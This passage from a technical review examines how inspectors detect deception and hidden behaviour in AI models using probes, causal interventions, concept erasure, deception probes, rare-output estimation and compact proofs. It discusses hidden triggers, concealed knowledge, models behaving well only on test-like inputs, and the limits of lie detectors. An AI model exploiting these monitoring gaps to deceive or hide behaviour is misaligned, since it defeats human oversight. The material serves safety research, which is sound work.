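The patterns held across 20 pairs of images, but each mismatch has a possible explanation that makes it less surprising. The probes had only 750 training images for vectors of 768 numbers, so a better probe might have found more information in the middle layers. Still, the information there does seem imprecise. When an image was reduced from three shapes to one, patching the remaining shape raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

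In the final layers, the shape patches can have little effect, because nothing can move from them to CLS after the last attention step. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention may still be writing the count from the patches into CLS. Patching CLS at that stage would then have no effect, because later layers would correct it. In that case, the model might still use the count stored in CLS if the count from the patches were missing, as with any redundant path.

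### Which features a truth probe depends on

A probe can also combine information that affects the output with information that doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer deceptively and looked at its choice between "True" and "False". They then ranked the 16,384 entries of a sparse autoencoder by how closely each entry's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in the entry's activity would affect the model's preference for "True".

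The two rankings shared only 12 of their top 100 entries, although chance would have produced fewer than one. The researchers then removed sets of 16 entries and counted how often the model's answer changed. The table also gives the relative change in the probe's reading.

| Entries removed | Answers changed | Change in probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment with the probe and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
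| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest by effect of a small change | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the 16 entries most aligned with the probe affected the probe's reading about three times as much as removing the entries that ranked high in both lists, but changed half as many answers. The inspector therefore can't identify the features that matter from the probe's weights alone.

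The title claims more than these results support. When the researchers removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of the answers changed, so the model uses at least some of what the probe decodes. The most effective set of entries in the table also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for how active each entry was. The study covers one layer of one model, and the ablation did not make the model honest. When the researchers removed the 16 entries that ranked high in both lists, nearly all the changes were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

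### Readable representations that don't steer the model

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examined how decodability and causal effect develop during training. It used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. The study covered six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages, with four kinds of short task. For each combination, Xun trained a linear probe to predict a property relevant to the answer, then added a vector in the probe's direction to the model's activations and compared the effect on the answer with that of random vectors of the same length.

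By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes at every model size scored at least 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every positive example above every negative one. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. In the largest model, they rose from 0.52 to 0.91 on the same scale and passed 0.9 only at the end of training. Adding the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it pushed the model away from the right answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

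Representations hardly ever became causal in these tests, although the paper's subtitle says that they become readable before they become causal. The five exceptions are weak evidence, since a threshold of two standard deviations would produce about two false positives in 48 tests. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was greater than the largest effect found anywhere, so the tests could have missed a small real effect. A smaller replication on another model family, OLMo-2, gave similar results, but Xun rated it weak.

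The near-perfect probes are less impressive given Pimentel and colleagues' argument. Even a barely trained model holds the information in its prompt, and some properties may be easy to read for that reason alone. A failed attempt to steer the model with a probe's direction is also ambiguous, because the model may use a different direction for that property.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows how much a probe's direction can depend on how researchers fit the probe. Its ordinary least-squares probes decoded their target but failed when the researchers intervened along their directions. Ridge probes, which penalise large weights, largely passed this test when the researchers used interventions to choose the strength of the penalty. These probes' directions closely matched those from a method that searches directly for causal effects.

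In the example network, a probe that reads only C recovers X perfectly, and so does one that weights A, B and C equally. Both minimise squared error, but adding a ridge penalty favours the equal weights. Moving the activations along the equal-weight direction changes the output because it changes A and B as well as C, while changing only C has no effect on the output. An inspector who tried only the C direction would conclude that the network doesn't use X.

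An intervention can also be too crude. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a model represented agreeing to please the user separately from agreeing because a statement was true. But adding a single direction derived from both couldn't affect one without affecting the other. According to the paper, finer interventions, for example on individual attention heads, might succeed.

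### The case for looking at unused information

If the activations at one layer, taken together across all positions, have no mutual information with a property, nothing computed from them can depend on that property. No finite number of causal tests gives an equally strong assurance. But the mutual information is almost never zero when the prompt determines the property. Showing that a linear probe can't recover the property proves much less, because the later layers aren't linear and could use information the probe misses.

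The better practical argument is that "unused" usually means unused for one output. The same information may affect a later output through the key-value cache. For example, a model's internal representation that it is being tested might leave its current answer unchanged but affect its next message. Different prompts or further training could also make an unused representation affect the output.

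The difference between information and causation matters especially to an inspector looking for concealed knowledge, because knowledge that a model conceals is by definition missing from its answers. In Ding and Zhang's experiment, someone who studied only the causes of the wrong answers could have missed that a probe could recover the correct answer.

The inspector still has to show that the model worked out the answer, because the prompt contained the evidence. One option is to compare the probe's score with that of a baseline that does little processing, as Pimentel and colleagues did with fastText. If a simple probe succeeds only on the model's later activations, the model has probably done some of the processing needed to reach the answer.

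A probe can be a useful detector even if what it reads isn't a cause, just as a barometer can warn of a storm without affecting the weather. Xun similarly distinguishes between using probes to detect and using their directions to steer, and finds support only for detection.

### The case for causal tests

Information can be decoded from all over a neural network, and most of it is harmless. Models also represent deception for innocent reasons, so an inspector who reports every trace of it will raise many false alarms. Changing the representation and checking whether the model's answer changes can show whether the model is using it to deceive someone.

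Causal tests are also better for explaining or correcting a particular answer. In the example network, an inspector can use them to find A and B. C is just as easy to read but doesn't help with either task.

A monitor that reads an unused copy can also fail without warning. If further training disconnected A and B from X and made them depend on something else, C would still equal X. A probe on C would still read X correctly, but its reading would no longer predict the output.

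However, evidence that a model doesn't use a representation is only as good as the test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in a Gemma model for whether earlier gains or losses had been realised. A linear probe could read the signal on new prompts, but changing it didn't reliably affect the risks the model chose. The paper leaves open whether this result is specific to tasks with numerical answers, to the concept or to the model.

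Causal methods also require restricting the reader, because an inspector who intervenes on a property first has to decide how the network encodes it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an inspector who allows arbitrarily complex encodings can match a network perfectly to any algorithm. With nonlinear encodings, the researchers could correctly predict the results of over 80% of interventions even in models with random weights. Limiting the search to linear encodings avoids this problem but would miss a variable stored like X in P and Q.

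## Finding every trace of a single concept

To check a model for honesty, an inspector may only need to find every place where the model represents one concept, such as "this statement is false", rather than explain the whole network. A trace of a concept is any set of activations from which a specified class of decoders can recover the concept, whether or not the network uses that information. Coverage of the concept is complete when the inspector has found all its traces.

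To test this, the inspector removes the traces and looks again:

1. Find traces with one class of readers, such as linear probes, and remove them with some edit, r.
2. Train a new reader from scratch on the edited activations. It should come from a more powerful class, 𝒱′, and learn from examples that played no part in the removal.
3. Compare it with the best constant guess, which ignores the activations and always gives the same answer.

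In terms of usable information, the edit passes if the new readers get nothing about the concept T from the edited activations:

$$I_{\mathcal V'}\big(r(R) \to T\big) = 0$$

Setting every activation to zero would also pass, so the edit has to leave other information intact.

No useful edit can hide a concept from an unlimited reader, because the activations normally determine the whole prompt. To hide it from a reader who knows all the facts, the inspector would have to delete most of what the statement says.

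### Removing one probe direction at a time

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) starts with a linear probe for the concept. The probe's coefficients form a direction, w, which the inspector scales to length 1 and subtracts from each activation x:

$$x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$$

The inspector then trains another probe on the result, removes its direction too, and repeats until new probes do no better than guessing. One round may not be enough, because if a probe on the example network relies only on C, removing C leaves A and B for the next probe to find.

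Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a concept by removing it from the activations with INLP and then running the rest of the model. Researchers treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model was using the concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) showed that this inference can fail because a probe's direction often encodes other information besides the concept.

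Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 2 for a false statement and −2 for a true one, and the second is 1 for politics and −1 for other topics. A probe for falsehood needs only the first number, but if most of the false statements in its training data are political, it may learn a slanted direction such as (0.8, 0.6). INLP then changes a false and a true political statement like this:

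$$(2,\,1) \to (0.24,\,-0.32), \qquad (-2,\,1) \to (-1.2,\,1.6)$$

Before the edit, a component that read the topic from the sign of the second number would have classified both statements as political. It now classifies the false one as non-political, so the edit has made its output depend on whether a statement is false.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, training produces a probe that also relies on correlated features, even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. The training method they analyse maximises the gap between the two classes, and a correlated feature can widen that gap. Later rounds of INLP can't undo this mixing of features, and enough rounds can erase everything in the activations.

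Their experiments didn't rely on those simplifying assumptions. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. When they removed sentence length from a classifier that detected number words, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing, whether or not length was correlated with the presence of a number word. On three real datasets, accuracy fell to chance or below 60% whenever the concept and the task were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all of these classifiers used the concept.

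Stopping early isn't a reliable solution. When length and the correct answer agreed in 80% of the sentences, accuracy began to drop after about seven rounds of removal. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's probabilities by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal began.

### Removing every linear trace at once

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the repeated search with a formula. It rests on a theorem about linear readers and convex losses, which include squared error and the usual loss for probabilities. For an activation h and a concept T, these three statements are equivalent:

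- No linear reader of h achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average of h is the same for every value of T.
- Every number in h has zero covariance with T.

A linear reader can't beat a constant guess when every class has the same average activation. If each activation is replaced with its class average, the reader's prediction becomes the average of its predictions for that class, and with a convex loss, averaging predictions never increases the loss. When the class averages are equal, the reader then receives the same vector every time and can only give a constant answer. If the averages differ, a reader that gives a small weight to the direction of the difference will beat the constant guess on the usual loss for probabilities.

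LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest edit, by average squared distance, that brings the covariance to zero:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula then subtracts the result from the original activation. For a concept with two values, this removes at most one direction.

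To compare the methods, the researchers repeated an amnesic probing experiment on BERT, whose activations have 768 dimensions. They removed information about a word's part of speech, which had 18 categories. INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. When they edited one layer at a time, INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so an inspector's conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech would depend on the removal method.

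### What zero covariance leaves open

The theorem is about loss, so a linear reader can sometimes still classify well. For example, suppose an activation is a single number that starts at 1 for a false statement and 0 for a true one, and is 2 lower if the statement is about politics. Three quarters of the false statements are political, but only a quarter of the true ones. The averages are equal:

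$$\text{false: } \tfrac34(-1) + \tfrac14(1) = -\tfrac12, \qquad \text{true: } \tfrac14(-2) + \tfrac34(0) = -\tfrac12$$

LEACE would leave this number unchanged. But a reader who knows the topic can identify every false statement, because false statements have the higher number within each topic. If true and false statements are equally common, a reader who doesn't know the topic can still be right 75% of the time by calling every statement below −½ false.

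*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of leakage in four image models. The researchers tested 85 pairs of facial attributes, using LEACE to erase one attribute in each pair while trying to keep the other. In every model, linear readers could still detect the erased attribute among images that had the same value of the other. The researchers also prove that if two attributes are correlated, linear erasure over the whole population must either leave such leakage or destroy the linear signal for the attribute to be kept.

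A reader can also succeed without any direct trace of the concept. In the example above, guessing from the topic alone would also be right 75% of the time. An inspector who leaves the topic readable therefore has to test the reader within each topic before concluding that the removal missed a trace of falsehood. The same paper warns against testing a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. A fully trained probe will score at chance on that data by construction, so its failure there doesn't show that it would fail on new data.

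Nonlinear readers are a larger gap. The nodes P and Q from the earlier cipher each have zero covariance with X, so LEACE would change neither, and a nonlinear reader could still recover X. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking all nonlinear readers generally requires either damaging other information or knowing in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a network could encrypt the concept.

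The guarantee also applies only to the activations that LEACE edits. If an inspector edits one position, attention can bring the concept back from another. Even if the inspector edits every position in a layer, later layers may recompute from the words that a statement is false. Earlier layers also keep their traces, and attention at later tokens can retrieve them from the key-value cache.

Belrose and colleagues address part of this problem with concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, run the edited activations into the next layer, fit LEACE again, and repeat this through the last layer. Fitting LEACE for every layer on the unedited model could fail, because each edit changes what later layers receive. But a layer can still compute the concept and use it internally before the next edit.

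"LEACE: Perfect linear concept erasure in closed form" reports that scrubbing parts of speech from Pythia-6.9B raised its loss from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions raised it only to 0.66. The paper calls this strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. But a program that predicts tokens from their overall frequency alone scores 2.66, and a model that had lost only parts of speech should do at least as well. The edits probably also put the model into states it can't handle. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose only from 0.69 to 1.73, which is easier to attribute to the missing concept.

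### What stronger readers recover

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) ran the removal test on 13 language models with three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. They edited activations from the middle layer of each model, trained a new MLP on the edited activations and compared its accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer. They also limited how much each method could reduce accuracy on a second concept, such as a person's profession.

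With a limit of five percentage points, the new reader scored an average of 18.6 points above the baseline after LEACE and 13.7 points after INLP. It was at chance in only 5 of the 39 model-concept pairs after LEACE, and in 8 after INLP. Results varied widely between concepts, and the linear methods were enough for sycophancy.

The paper's own method, MANCE, repeatedly trains an MLP to predict the concept and shifts each activation to make the prediction less certain. It moves activations only in directions along which similar, unedited activations vary. A version that starts with LEACE and another simple edit reduced the new reader's performance to chance in 34 of the 38 combinations where it stayed within the limit.

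That result doesn't prove that no trace remains, as the researchers acknowledge. MANCE uses MLPs to identify what to remove, and the test uses an MLP too, so another kind of reader might recover more. The researchers also appear to have chosen the best stopping point on the same data they used for the final scores. In 12 of 13 models, the reader predicted gender no better than chance, while profession remained almost as readable as before. Since gender and profession correlate strongly in this dataset, a better reader could perhaps have predicted gender from profession.

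Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used several kinds of nonlinear reader and reported the result from the most accurate one. In their main tests on BERT, the best earlier method left the concept readable at 8 to 14 points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, reached chance but lost varying amounts of useful information, generally less when the researchers told it which task mattered. Avitan and colleagues found that Obliviator reached chance in only 13 of their 39 combinations under the five-point limit. The two results are compatible because Obliviator can erase more when it is allowed to do more damage.

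### Completeness against selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures both sides of this trade-off. Completeness is how fully an edit removes or changes the target concept. Selectivity here means how little the edit changes other concepts, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe. For removal, completeness compares a separate probe's probabilities, P̂, with a uniform guess, U, over the concept's k possible values:

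$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat P,\, U)$$

The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. If a concept has two values and the probe still assigns 90% probability to one of them, δ is 0.4 and completeness is 0.2.

The researchers edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. To test selectivity, they measured the effect on another noun, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". The table gives results for the final layer, with each method at the strength that best balanced the two scores.

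| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Removes the concept, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| RLACE | Removes the concept, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | Switches to the other value, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| FGSM | Switches to the other value, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still assigned one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. AlterRep uses the same probe directions as INLP, but moves a singular subject's activation to the plural side instead of deleting the difference between singular and plural.

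The test may partly explain INLP's low score. The separate probe was trained only on normal activations, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the probe might classify an erased activation confidently without any evidence. Avitan and colleagues avoid this problem by training a new probe on the edited activations, which is a better test of whether any trace remains. A probe trained before the edit is useful for studying how the model's later layers might respond to the edited activations, because those layers also learned from unedited ones.

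### Traces and causes in the example network

If the inspector applies LEACE to A and B, both become 0.5 on every input, so the output no longer depends on X. But a trace of X remains in C, and a new reader can still recover X perfectly from it.

Erasing X only from C would remove a trace without changing the output. The complete list of traces is A, B and C, but only A and B are causes.

The choice of edit also affects the output. LEACE sets A, B and C to 0.5 when applied to all three together, and the output is always 1. INLP with a probe that weights them equally sets all three to 0, and the output is always 0. Both edits remove X completely, so an inspector can't attribute a particular new output to the missing concept alone.

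### How much of the state lie detectors read

Researchers who build deception probes usually want one reliable trace, which they can find without reading most of the network. The probes in *Telling FIBS* read six fixed layers, between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, so they would leave 54 layers of a 60-layer model unread.

Deception can be readable in many more places. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models. In every model, the probes beyond 30% of the depth had an AUROC above 0.996, meaning they ranked a random deceptive example above a random honest one more than 99.6% of the time. The largest model has 62 layers, so more than 40 of them contained a readable signal. Erasing that signal only at the layer with the best score would leave it in the earlier layers.

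Some of these signals may not be traces of deception. The probes already scored above 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers, and the paper warns that they might be detecting the model's instructions. It therefore excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer. An inspector who erased everything these probes detect might remove information about the instructions and still miss cases where the model chose to deceive without being told to.

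A probe's performance also depends on which token it reads. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) compares several choices of token for one lie-detecting direction. The table gives the AUROC at three layers and, in brackets, the share of lies flagged at the benchmark's threshold.

| Token read | Layer 20 | Layer 40 | Layer 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the reply | 0.739 (42%) | 0.825 (38%) | 0.822 (33%) |
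| First token of the reply | 0.753 (33%) | 0.863 (23%) | 0.876 (14%) |
| Last token of the reply | 0.843 (31%) | 0.880 (42%) | 0.882 (35%) |

At the first token of the reply, the probe ranked lies above honest answers more reliably in later layers, but it flagged fewer of the lies. The best place to apply the probe therefore depends on whether the inspector wants to rank answers or flag lies. Even at its best in the table, the probe flagged only 42% of the lies, so the absence of a flag would be weak evidence of honesty.

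OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra also mentions probes. According to the passage quoted in the commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, OpenAI used them to identify refusals in capability tests, then counted those refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model could do. The passage doesn't specify whether the probes read activations or only text. It is about refusals, so it provides no evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI checked for deception.

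Monitoring a model's internals across many transcripts, as described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, makes an inspector more likely to see rare behaviour, but doesn't by itself increase how much of the model's state they read for each transcript.

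## Covering inputs that were never run

All the measurements described so far, including causal scrubbing scores, depend on the inputs researchers choose. To support a claim such as "a model will never lie", an inspector also has to cover inputs that nobody has run. Running them all is impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

A small change to the example network shows what an inspector could miss. Suppose N follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and, as before, a variance of 100, and a new rule makes the network output 1 whenever N is at least 50, five standard deviations above the mean. N reaches 50 on about three inputs in ten million, and the rule changes the output only when X is 0, so the altered network differs from the original on about one input in seven million. An inspector who runs a million random inputs has an 87% chance of seeing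 no difference, but someone who can choose N can trigger the rule at will.

### What a clean test record establishes

If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

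After a million tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below three in a million. A model that handles a billion requests could still fail 3,000 times. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when an event's probability is far below 1/n, a set of n random samples will almost always contain no examples of it. The inspector then can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰ by sampling.

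The bound also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive later. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are not a thousand independent tests. Rare inputs can become common, especially when people search for them, as with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). If the mean of N in the altered network rose from 0 to 50, the rule would apply to half of all inputs, and the million clean tests would be irrelevant.

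Looking inside the network helps here, because the threshold of 50 is part of the network even if no test input reaches it.

### Proof as the strictest form of coverage

A proof can cover every input in a specified set, including those that nobody has run. The simplest proof is to run them all. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds to test whether understanding a network allows a shorter proof. Each model receives four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. The models have one attention head and no MLPs, and they get 99.92% of sequences right on average.

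There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so brute force is feasible. It takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations per model and gives the exact accuracy. Each additional number in the sequence would multiply the number of operations by more than 64.

The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A model gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Knowing this, and using some mathematics about attention, the researchers could check far fewer cases. Instead of checking the sequence (5, 9, 40, 20), for example, they could check simpler ones such as (5, 5, 40, 20) and (9, 9, 40, 20). If the model gets all the related simpler sequences right, it must get the original right too.

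This is the table's cubic proof, whose number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by calculating limits for different parts of the network separately.

| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

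The third column counts the values that someone would still have to observe if the proof's assumptions about the network's structure were correct. Brute force relies on no such assumptions, so it leaves a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 values. It needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower.

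Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they must assume the worst case for anything they don't calculate. Suppose one part of a network adds either 0 or 10 to the score of the right answer, and another part adds 10 exactly when the first adds 0. The total is always 10, but a proof that finds the minimum of each part separately can only guarantee a total of 0. The refinement in the table reduces this kind of loss by calculating only once some of the variation that two parts share. Without it, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the models' accuracy doesn't change.

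Gross and colleagues describe a proof as an ablation that sets the unexplained parts of the network to their most damaging values. This test is much harder to pass than causal scrubbing, which uses random replacements, and the researchers identify unexplained noise as the main obstacle.

For example, the largest component of the matrix that determines attention in their models is about 620 times the size of the next, so a very simple approximation of the whole matrix is accurate. But the matrix is a product of several others, and when the researchers approximated each of those separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's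 layers.

A proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy covers every sequence, but it allows the model to be wrong on nearly 790,000 of them. The inspector also has to formally define the property to be proved, which is easy for "outputs the largest number" and much harder for "deceives the user".

Gross and colleagues also tested their method on 604 models trained on sequences of other lengths. They left more complex tasks and models with MLPs to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later papers that use compact proofs, and presents the method as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation by its accuracy and simplicity. A proof of this kind for a large language model is still a distant goal.

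### Estimates instead of guarantees

Worst-case assumptions are usually too pessimistic. If a hundred unrelated errors are each either +1 or −1, their total could reach 100, but its size is typically about 10. Gross and colleagues suggested that typical-case estimates might solve their noise problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has been developing such estimates, which it calls "heuristic arguments". Someone making a heuristic argument presumes that quantities are unrelated until they find a reason they aren't, and then takes that reason into account.

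Suppose an inspector of the altered example network knows only the mean and variance of N. The inspector can prove only that N reaches 50 on at most 3.8% of inputs, because some distributions with that mean and variance reach 50 that often. A heuristic argument that assumes a bell curve gives the right answer, three in ten million, without running the network. But the assumption could have been wrong. If, in every 72 inputs, N were 60 on one, −60 on another and 0 on the rest, it would have the same mean and variance but would reach 50 on 1.4% of inputs.

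Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an output that counts as catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. An inspector could estimate this from about three million samples by measuring each condition separately, but would need about 10¹⁸ samples to observe a catastrophe directly. The estimate is only valid if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

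ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 20 bits, which allows about a million inputs, and its structure suggests an average output of 0. If an inspector runs 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 every time, ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100 divided by a million, or 0.0001, unless the inspector could explain why the other inputs should also produce 1. This caution makes sense if the inspector suspects that the model behaves well only on inputs that look like tests.

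### ARC's experiments on rare outputs

In 2024, Wu and Hilton tried to estimate how often small language models would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They used three transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text in which each token was independent of the others. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, and chose target tokens that ranked first with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually find no examples.

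One approach was importance sampling. The researchers drew inputs from a new distribution, q, that favours the rare output, and corrected for the change from the original distribution, p:

$$P(\text{output } t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 when the model M outputs t and 0 otherwise. If an input that produces t is 1,000 times as likely under the new distribution as under the original, each sample of it counts as a thousandth of a hit.

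The other approach extrapolated from the model's activations. In one version, the researchers split the final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part then turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

In Wu and Hilton's tests, importance sampling and extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally more accurate than extrapolation. But importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that produce the rare output, and an inspector may be unable to find the trigger for a hidden behaviour. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation for this reason.

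One existing scoring rule gives an estimate q of a true probability p a penalty of p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one ten times too high gets 1.4. This suits an inspector who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a danger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules for the same problem, along with a method that reaches the rare event in stages. For example, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸ can be split into eight steps that each have a probability of one in ten, which is high enough to measure easily.

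### Progress since 2025

ARC's current work depends on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own size, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation doesn't have to make sense to a person, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling in the hardest cases would do much better on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

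The clearest result so far is for MLPs with random weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate the average output without running any inputs. They start with the distribution of the inputs and work out how each layer changes it. At each layer they keep track of means, variances and covariances, plus further statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For a network of width n and fixed depth, and for small enough errors ε, the two methods take time proportional to:

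$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{mechanistic estimate: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the new method sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling needed for the same accuracy. Its advantage was greater on rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method's error was sometimes below 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could usefully measure with similar computation.

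The method does not yet work on trained networks, which are the ones an inspector cares about. It leaves out statistics that training can make important, much as N could have the variance of a bell curve but reach 50 far more often. The estimators also break down as networks get deeper, according to AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve them. AIcrowd calls the goal of handling trained networks "remarkably hard".

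*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher's personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding a trained network's structure and giving it to an estimator. Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the distribution of real users' prompts. The researcher would learn that distribution from samples, since the world hasn't been optimised to fool the inspector. The model may have been, so the researcher insists on understanding it mechanistically. A claim about rare failures would then still depend on how well the samples represented future use.

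### Decomposing the weights

Decomposing a network's weights could help cover inputs that were never run, because the weights are the same for every input. Unlike a dictionary of activations, parts that add up to the network's weights can't leave out a mechanism altogether, even if the network rarely uses it.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how an earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for such parts. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters, then runs the network with only the sum of the most important ones. Training adjusts the parts so that this reduced network gives the original output, all the parts sum to the original weights, and each part stays simple. The stochastic version instead trains a second network to predict which parts are unnecessary on each input, and checks the predictions by wholly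 or partly removing those parts in random combinations.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended this approach to a complete, though small, language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix W as:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each part reads one direction in the activations, V, and writes to one direction, U. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the parts leave over, so the parts and Δ add up exactly to the original matrix by definition. That alone shows very little, because someone could set every part to zero and put the whole matrix in Δ. The researchers therefore train Δ to be small and test the network without it. The loss then rises only from 2.71 to 2.72, a level the original model had reached after 82% of its training. They didn't decompose the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back,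 which contain more than half of the model's parameters.

The network uses about 10,000 parts in total and needs an average of 205 of them to process each token. When the researchers kept only the parts that their method selected as necessary for each token, the loss rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The full set of parts therefore accounts for the weights much better than the selected parts account for the model's behaviour.

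Bushnaq and colleagues show that parts can sum exactly to a network's weights and reproduce its output on every training input without explaining how the network works. Someone could build a giant lookup table by inventing a separate part for each input that produces the right output for that input alone, then adding one more part to make the total equal the original weights.

One way to exclude the lookup table is to require that the network's output stay the same whichever combination of unnecessary parts is removed. The lookup table fails because leaving in parts that belong to other inputs would disrupt the answer. If a decomposition meets the requirement, explanations of different inputs can also be combined, because the parts needed for one don't interfere with another.

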